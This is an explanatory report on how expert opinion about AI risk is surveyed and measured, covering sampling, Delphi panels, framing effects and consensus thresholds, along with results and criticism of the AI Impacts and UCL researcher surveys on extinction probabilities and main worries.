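# Expert views on AI risk, and whether experts and governments agree on safeguards

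## How expert opinion on AI risk is measured and what counts as agreement

In expert surveys on AI risk, researchers ask people with special knowledge of artificial intelligence how likely it is to cause serious harm, how large the harm could be, and what developers and governments should do about it. Researchers have run large surveys since 2016 and ran a few smaller ones before then. The harms range from fraud and false information to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Many of the questions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Others concern safeguards, which are measures that developers adopt or governments require to reduce the risk from an AI system.

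Researchers ask experts about the worst harms from AI mainly because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. In *FAQ*, a note on how the research group AI Impacts runs its surveys, Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough. The argument for using them is that any policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, usually an unstated one.

These surveys define "catastrophic" differently. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a far lower threshold, such as more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The same person could answer 2% to the first question and 20% to the second without contradiction.

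### Who counts as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so each research team builds its own list of people to invite, called a sampling frame. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, drew instead on people who had written AI papers in an online preprint repository, which brought in scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Saeri and colleagues accepted people who had at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or had made three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

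The groups surveyed have different kinds of knowledge. Published machine-learning researchers understand the models but may never have thought about how a ministry enforces a rule. Company staff see systems before release, but they also have money and careers at stake. Safety specialists have usually spent the most time studying the harms, though some entered the field because they were already worried. Officials know what a state can do in practice. Superforecasters have a record of assigning unusually accurate probabilities in forecasting tournaments, mostly to events that resolve within a few years. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consists of risk specialists, and that specialists often put higher probabilities on extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

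Survey results can depend heavily on which experts are asked. For an early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups: participants at a philosophy conference, who were often critical of claims about easy progress in AI; participants at a conference committed to building artificial general intelligence; members of a Greek association of published AI researchers; and a set of senior, mostly technical academics. Any "expert view" pooled from these groups depends partly on how many people from each group reply.

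Some surveys poll self-selected audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a question about AI-caused extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a nearly identical question. Sampling alone doesn't explain the gap, since the Harvard survey also had respondents choose from ranges, added a qualifying word to the question and took place more than two years later.

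The response rate, the share of invited people who answered, also needs checking because it depends on which answers are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors; 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260. Their published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. Counting only the analysed answers gives 4.3%, and Grace puts the same survey at 4%. Saeri and colleagues have no response rate for their full sample because they recruited partly through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Their 20% covers only the people they invited directly or through colleagues' referrals.

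A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. Research teams try to limit this bias by withholding the survey's specific topic. The invitation for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) described it only as a survey about AI, and 6.2% of recipients took part. AI Impacts also pays respondents, about $50 each in 2023, and has compared their demographics with those of people who did not respond. Its best check was to look separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median extinction estimate matched that of the whole group. This makes it unlikely that the headline figure came from people with a strong interest in AI and its dangers, but respondents may still differ from non-respondents in other ways.

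### Four instruments

The most common method is a one-off questionnaire that each person fills in alone, typically in about 15 minutes. To fit in more questions, researchers often give each one to a random subset of respondents. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 participants, but 1,321 of them answered the most widely asked of three extinction questions. Nearly everyone answered some version of the question, though readers have mistaken the lower count for people skipping the topic. The relevant number for any result is how many people answered that question, which can be much smaller than the number in the paper's title.

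Survey answers can change with the wording of a question or with what it suggests, which is known as a framing effect. For example, researchers can ask "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" or "What is the chance within 20 years?" Answers to the two forms should be compatible because they concern the same belief, but they are not. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first AI Impacts survey, describes a gap between the two forms on every forecasting question. In the 2023 round, the estimated wait for machines that outperform human workers at every task was 17 years when respondents supplied the dates and 34 when they supplied the probabilities. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight.

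O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions because they think such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field. They asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The framing of this question also affects the answers. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction may still name misinformation as the top worry because it is happening now, so if few people name extinction, that is not evidence that the rest think it impossible.

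A Delphi study is a survey in rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, at first for military forecasting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes how a study usually runs. A hand-picked group answers anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and each member may revise their answers. The process stops when answers settle, when the group reaches an agreed level of consensus, or after a set number of rounds. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that over 70% of studies simply run for a fixed number of rounds.

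Anonymity in a Delphi study keeps a famous professor from dominating the discussion, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that were only misunderstandings. But the exchange also creates some pressure to conform. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, cite an experiment in which participants moved towards the group's view more readily once they learned that over 75% of the group agreed. Agreement in a final round therefore reflects both persuasion and conformity, which are difficult to separate. Delphi panels are also not meant to be statistically representative of a profession, as a random sample would be.

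Repeated forecasting panels question the same people several times, so organisers can track how each member's answers change. When a survey draws a new sample each year, its results can shift because opinions changed or because different people replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an early example of repeated questioning, a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. More recent panels add questions with dates and clear conditions so that organisers can score the answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, where lower is better. A person who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores 0.04, and one who gave 50% scores 0.25. These scores build up over months or a few years, but they provide little direct evidence about the accuracy of a member's estimate of extinction by 2100, which nobody will be able to score in time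 to use it.

Open letters, such as those of 2023 and 2026 on AI risk, differ from surveys. An organiser writes a text and people sign it, but nobody records how many saw it and declined, so a thousand signatures could be most of a field or a small fraction of it. Signatories also accept the whole text, including any sentence they would have written differently. A letter does show that particular named people were willing to attach their reputations to a position. For a well-known scientist or a company head, that can be more informative than an anonymous survey response.

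### Medians, means and spread

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and their answers, in percent, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70. The median, or middle of the ordered list, is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. Both are 5, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 163, divided by ten, which is 16.3%.

The two highest answers account for 120 of the 163 points. If the person who said 70% had said 20%, the mean would drop to 11.3% and the median would not change. Nobody in the group gave the mean, 16.3%, as an answer, and only three of the ten gave a higher number, so the median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is useful to a planner who has no reason to trust one of the ten over another and might treat each as equally likely to be right. The single answer of 70% adds seven percentage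 points to the mean, while the median would be the same if that person had said 7%.

A newspaper could accurately report from this list that experts put the risk at 5%, that they put it at 16% on average, or that four in ten put it at 10% or higher. None of these figures shows how far apart the experts are. Ten people who all answered 5% would also have a median of 5%. Researchers usually show the spread with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers and here runs from 1% to 20%.

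### Agreement scales and consensus thresholds

Questions about policy mostly use agreement scales. Respondents read a statement, for instance that developers should let outside auditors examine their models, and pick an option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The agreement share is the percentage who somewhat or strongly agree, so it combines weak and strong support. Statements that mention no drawbacks are also easy to support.

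The measured level of agreement also depends on how "don't know" answers are counted. If 56 of 100 respondents agree, 24 are neutral or disagree and 20 choose "don't know", the agreement share is 56% of everyone but 70% of those with an opinion. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against offering "I do not know" in a Delphi study because panellists are experts and can revise a first guess later, but Saeri and colleagues did offer it.

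Researchers then often declare a consensus when the share passes a threshold. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 Delphi studies in health, the field that uses the method most, and found thresholds from 40% to 100%, most commonly 70%, 75% and 80%. The 70% threshold has no theoretical basis, but it is well above a bare majority and low enough that a mixed panel will sometimes reach it, and earlier studies used it.

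The choice matters a great deal. Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, took the final answers from two finished Delphi studies on which results medical trials should measure, one about newborn care and one about gastroschisis, a birth defect of the abdominal wall. They applied nine published consensus rules to the same data. Scores ran from 1 to 9, and four of the rules gave these counts of agreed items:

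| Rule for counting an item as agreed | Gastroschisis (87 items) | Newborn care (114 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of participants score it above 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Over 75% score it 7 to 9 | 25 | 21 |
| Over 70% score it 7 to 9 and under 15% score it 1 to 3 | 27 | 24 |
| Over 80% score it 6 to 9 | 39 | 44 |

The 80% rule lets through more items than the 75% rule because it counts a score of 6 as support, so the percentage alone does not show how strict a rule is. Khodyakov and colleagues say that fewer answer options also make consensus easier to reach. They tested five kinds of measure, and the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. Like Webbe and colleagues, they advise setting the rule before seeing any answers. This stops researchers from later choosing a cutoff that makes their results look better, though the cutoff is still arbitrary.

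Random sampling also makes survey results somewhat imprecise. In a random sample of 100 people, a 70% result has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so 68% and 72% are for practical purposes the same finding.

Some rules instead measure how tightly answers cluster. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate, on a five-point scale, who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. They counted a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. A panel could meet that rule by agreeing that some group is only moderately responsible, so readers who see a consensus reported still have to check what the experts agreed on.

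### Three questions inside the word "agree"

How much experts agree with one another depends on the spread of their answers. Measuring this requires the full distribution of replies to one question from a known sampling frame, preferably split by type of expert, since a reassuring average can hide two opposing groups. Agreement on risk is also separate from agreement on safeguards. In the invented group of ten, the person who said 1% and the person who said 50% might both want companies to report serious incidents, for different reasons.

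Only a survey that asks officials and experts identically worded questions at about the same time can settle whether the two groups give the same answers. Comparisons between experts and the public show how hard this is to arrange. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared machine-learning researchers' answers from 2019 with American adults' answers from 2018, but the questions were not always identical. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from around the world with the British public, and they warn against reading the comparison too precisely. Surveying officials adds a further difficulty, because a civil servant who fills in an anonymous questionnaire gives a personal opinion, which may differ from their government's policy.

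Comparing government policy with expert opinion requires documents as well as surveys. Governments state their positions in laws, signed declarations and officials' public statements, which differ in weight. A law in force binds companies and may carry penalties, while a declaration is usually a political promise, and a minister can quickly abandon a position taken in a speech. The comparison also has to be made separately for each safeguard. If experts favour independent audits before a model's release and a law requires developers to publish their own safety plans, the two overlap only in part. The absence of a rule is harder to interpret, because a government that has not required audits may have rejected the idea or never considered it. Even when a law matches what experts want, the match alone does not show that expert opinion influenced lawmakers.

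## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts has given published AI researchers nearly the same questionnaire four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey went to a random half of those who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues added four more venues and emailed 20,066 addresses, about 1,600 of which bounced. They received 2,778 replies, which to their knowledge made it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 results in October 2025, but the researchers had answered in the year after ChatGPT came out.

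AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results would be out soon. AI Impacts has since released them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The figures below come from the 2023 wave unless another year is given, because that wave is larger and the published criticism and replies mostly concern it.

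### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Every respondent assessed the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

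Near the end of the questionnaire, each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's results page.

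| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
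| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Answers to each question also varied widely. For the most widely asked of the three extinction questions, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. On the overall-impact question, one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

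The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median and mean estimates were higher. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, found the same inconsistency a year earlier and suggested that it might be chance, because different people had answered the two questions. That was reasonable for groups of 149 and 162, but the 2023 groups were several times larger, and the 3.2-point difference between their means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would seldom happen by chance. Perhaps the estimates were higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

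The overall-impact question got the lowest mean, although one would expect it to get the highest numbers because "extremely bad" covers other disasters as well as extinction and the question assumes that very capable machines will arrive. Respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, which may have held the high answers down. Across the questions, the means vary by a factor of two with the wording, while the medians stay at 5% or 10%.

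News reports in January 2024 described these results as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. The questions don't support that claim, because all of them included outcomes that people would survive. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

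### Optimists who also see a serious risk

On the overall-impact question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to the two good outcomes, 27% to the two bad ones and 21% to a roughly neutral result. Of the optimists, 48% (about a third of the whole sample) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Dividing the field into people who expect AI to go well and people who fear it would therefore misclassify many respondents.

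Concern about the worst outcomes did not rise between the waves, even though ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters came out between the last two. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed. The median for an extremely good outcome had fallen earlier, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later waves. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey by another team, reported a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome, though it worded the question differently.

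### Nearer harms, safety research and the pace of progress

A separate question listed eleven possible harms and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These were the harms that most of the 1,345 respondents rated as deserving "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Harm | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
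| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

A sixth harm, unjust bias in AI systems, also passed 50%. Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven harms by how much extreme concern they drew, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set came seventh. That ranking is consistent with the open question from O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3% raised existential risk as their main worry. The ratings are limited, however, because respondents could mark every harm as a serious concern without having to choose between them, and more than 30% marked even the lowest-rated harm that way. A high rating can also mean that a harm is likely, that it would be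 terrible, or both, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, 22% wanted no change and 8% wanted less. The share wanting more was 49% in 2016, and most of the increase had come by 2022. The survey defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. Its examples ranged from making models easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risk, so the definition probably attracted support from people with quite different worries. Half the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI models, which made no measurable difference to the answers.

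Although 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, support was weaker for work on one specific problem. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system will pursue the goal it was given even if that goal leaves out things people care about, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts reported that 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable.

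On the pace of AI development the field was split. Respondents chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred pace | Share of 675 respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% of respondents preferred AI progress to be slower than it was at the time, and 38% preferred it to be faster. Most did not want a slowdown even though the question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection that a careful developer would fall behind its rivals. Respondents were comparing against the speed of progress in 2023, so their answers don't show what they would say about a faster pace.

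Most respondents (55%) said that concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. This is compatible with the extinction figures, because a researcher can think that the public worries about the wrong things and still see a real danger. Most respondents (61%) also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a leading AI system's choices.

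### 2047 or 2116

The survey included two questions about when machines would overtake people at everything. One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. A different group of 774 estimated the date for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption, and both excluded work where being human is inherently an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

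Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Respondents who expect an event very late, or never, strongly affect this date. If four respondents in ten gave the event no chance before 2100, the average could reach 50% by then only if the other six gave it an average probability of about 83%.

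| Forecast | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, or very nearly. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart, and in earlier waves the gap was even larger. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so a difference between the groups is a poor explanation for a gap this size. It looks like a framing effect, in which the word "occupation" or something else about the second question led people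 to give much later dates.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference but suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through actual jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered physical work for occupations but not for tasks, or answered about adoption despite being instructed not to.

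Other answers contain the same kind of contradiction. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. That is three years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task. They put the automation of the AI researcher's job even later.

The 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation (2116) are 69 years apart, about five times the 13 years by which the first forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Neither date is therefore much use for planning. Comparing surveys from different years is safer because the wording stayed the same, and both dates moved much earlier in 2023. A cruder method gives a result closer to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had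 covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and 93 for full automation when respondents were asked directly. But each of the cruder estimates covers only one research area, and nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

Both headline dates are still in the future, but progress on some narrower milestones has been faster than forecast. By 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, more than twenty years before the survey's even-odds date. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This belief is weaker evidence than a finished system, but the survey's date for that milestone was after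 2050. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for general AI had already moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

Automating AI research could speed up everything that follows. The 2023 survey presented the argument that AI systems could come to do nearly all research and so accelerate their own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the respondents, 53% thought this argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right. On a related question, the median estimates were a 20% chance that a speed-up of about that size would come within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would come within thirty.

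### The critics and the replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main complaints after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already expect AI to end in disaster. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

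Only one of the four questions on extinction-level outcomes assumes that such machines are possible, so the criticism of that assumption doesn't apply to the other three. Those ask about future AI in general, which lets a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible answer 0%, and their median answers were no lower. Critics also say the survey primes people to think about doom. Grace replied in October 2025 that half the respondents had rated everyday harms such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction.

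Dietterich's refusal is a reason for caution. If researchers who reject the premise stay away, the survey loses the people most likely to give low numbers. Grace has only a little evidence on how common this is. In 2024 the team invited people who declined to give their reasons for doing so, and two of the twelve who did mentioned the consequences they expected such research to have. Grace takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If that is right for 2023, if all of those people would have answered 0%, and if the other non-respondents think like the people who took part, then the median for everyone invited would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which Grace says is still 5%. This result depends mostly on the last assumption, which nobody can check directly.

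Critics also objected to the 15% response rate. Grace and colleagues compare it with an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The rate is therefore ordinary, but comparing respondents with non-respondents gives better evidence about bias. The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

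Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. The median was 10% among respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia, so having too few of them would lower the overall figure. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had suggested that busy senior people would ignore the invitation and leave the survey to junior ones. The citation figures support her suggestion, but the effect on the results seems small. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The difference was somewhat larger for people who had spent twenty years or more in their field, at 48%.

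People could also have left once they saw what the survey was about, and 492 of the 3,270 who opened it answered nothing. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw an opinion question answered it, so few respondents can have quit because of the extinction questions.

Mitchell also objected that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 gave much the same answers as those from the original two, but this does not answer the objection, because all six venues publish mainly technical work. The survey therefore reflects the views of technical AI researchers, and people who study AI's effects on society might rank the harms differently.

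Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. That is true of three of the four questions. The question about losing control gives a cause, though not in detail, and it drew the highest estimates, so it isn't clear that more detail would have lowered them.

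Another worry is that people unused to thinking about tiny probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which a group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. One reply is that someone who means a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that such confusion cannot explain the many answers of 10% and above. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher median, 9%, than those who had thought little about it, but this is limited evidence against confusion because worry may have led them to think about it. As far as Grace knows, nobody has repeated the experiment, and a version run on AI researchers would be the most direct test.

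Some critics object to the survey's funding. The 2023 wave received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Anyone can check the calculations, because the questions and anonymised answers are public. Tom Adamczewski reworked the data for *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and released the code, although AI Impacts published that report too. A funder's interests, or the team's own, could more easily affect the choice of questions than the calculations, and open data cannot make up for questions that were left out.

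The team's affiliations might also attract sympathetic respondents. In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI, had done so, and was told there was no data. Grace later reported that in 2022 the team sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including none, and that each got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation changed as well. The stronger evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median answer, 5%.

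Dietterich's broadest complaint was that most respondents do not analyze the risks carefully and do not have to back up their numbers. Grace largely accepts this, but argues in the October 2025 reply that the figures at least disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Dietterich wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail, and Grace also thinks such analysis would often be a better response to the survey than acting on its exact numbers.

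## Two surveys that compare experts with the public

Between June and October 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) and another at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked AI experts questions that pollsters had also asked the public. Neither team asked anyone to estimate the probability of human extinction. The UCL team wanted to know what researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer, and Pew wanted to know where experts and ordinary Americans disagree.

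### What UCL asked and whom

O'Donovan and colleagues built their sampling frame from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed about 60% of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment.

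Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector, so the results mostly describe academics rather than staff of frontier AI companies. Respondents named 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey was only in English, which probably kept some researchers out.

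The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 written answers. The team tried sorting them with topic-modelling software, but it didn't help, so they read and labelled the answers by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this work and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team doesn't report how often a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

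These were the eight most common worries, with three others for comparison:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
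| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 answers. No single worry dominated, and the order depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to 12%, more than the top entry in the table, although the true share is probably lower because one answer could count in several of them. Concerns about how people use AI also have a larger share when merged, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

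The categories also overlap. The team's example of misuse, an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", could as easily be malicious use. Karanam notes that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case. Someone thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone thinking of a student cheating in an exam could both have written "misuse". The 3.4% who named an existential threat may therefore not include everyone who had a catastrophe in mind, since some may have described it in other words.

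Respondents' main worries varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

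O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", whose harms come mainly from how people use it, rather than as a potential superintelligence. The answers about worries fit that view. The finding that 51% think artificial general intelligence is inevitable fits it less well, though a researcher can expect such systems to arrive and still worry more about how people are using the present ones.

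### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL team presents the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and it may seem to conflict with the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys. But the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers had answered both questions like this:

| Researchers | Chance they give to extinction or disempowerment | Main worry |
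|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Misinformation, jobs or hype |
| 13 | 5% | Bias |
| 44 | 10% | Malicious use or concentration of power |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

If we rank the 100 researchers by their estimates, the middle two both say 5%, so the median is 5%. Forty-seven give at least 10%, the same share as on the most widely asked extinction question in 2023, but only three name extinction as their main worry. A newspaper could accurately report either that just 3% of these researchers are most worried about extinction or that nearly half see at least a 10% chance of something about that bad.

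The median estimate and the share of researchers who named extinction hardly constrain each other. If all 100 researchers had put the chance at 5% but named misinformation, the median would be the same and the share would be zero. They could also all have put the chance at 0.1% and still named extinction, because it would be so much worse than their other concerns.

The UCL survey's results depended heavily on the form of the question. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). When the survey asked for one main worry, 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation. Respondents who named a different main worry may still think AI-generated misinformation is harmful, and the same is true of extinction. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues found that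 overreliance on AI came eighth among their experts' top concerns and twentieth when experts rated severity.

One can reasonably argue that the two results are related. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of literal extinction means about 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed that figure and ranked worries by expected deaths would almost certainly put extinction first. Few respondents did, so the 5% may be a number people give when a survey asks for one and rarely think about otherwise.

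I think there is something to this, but not enough to discard the estimates.

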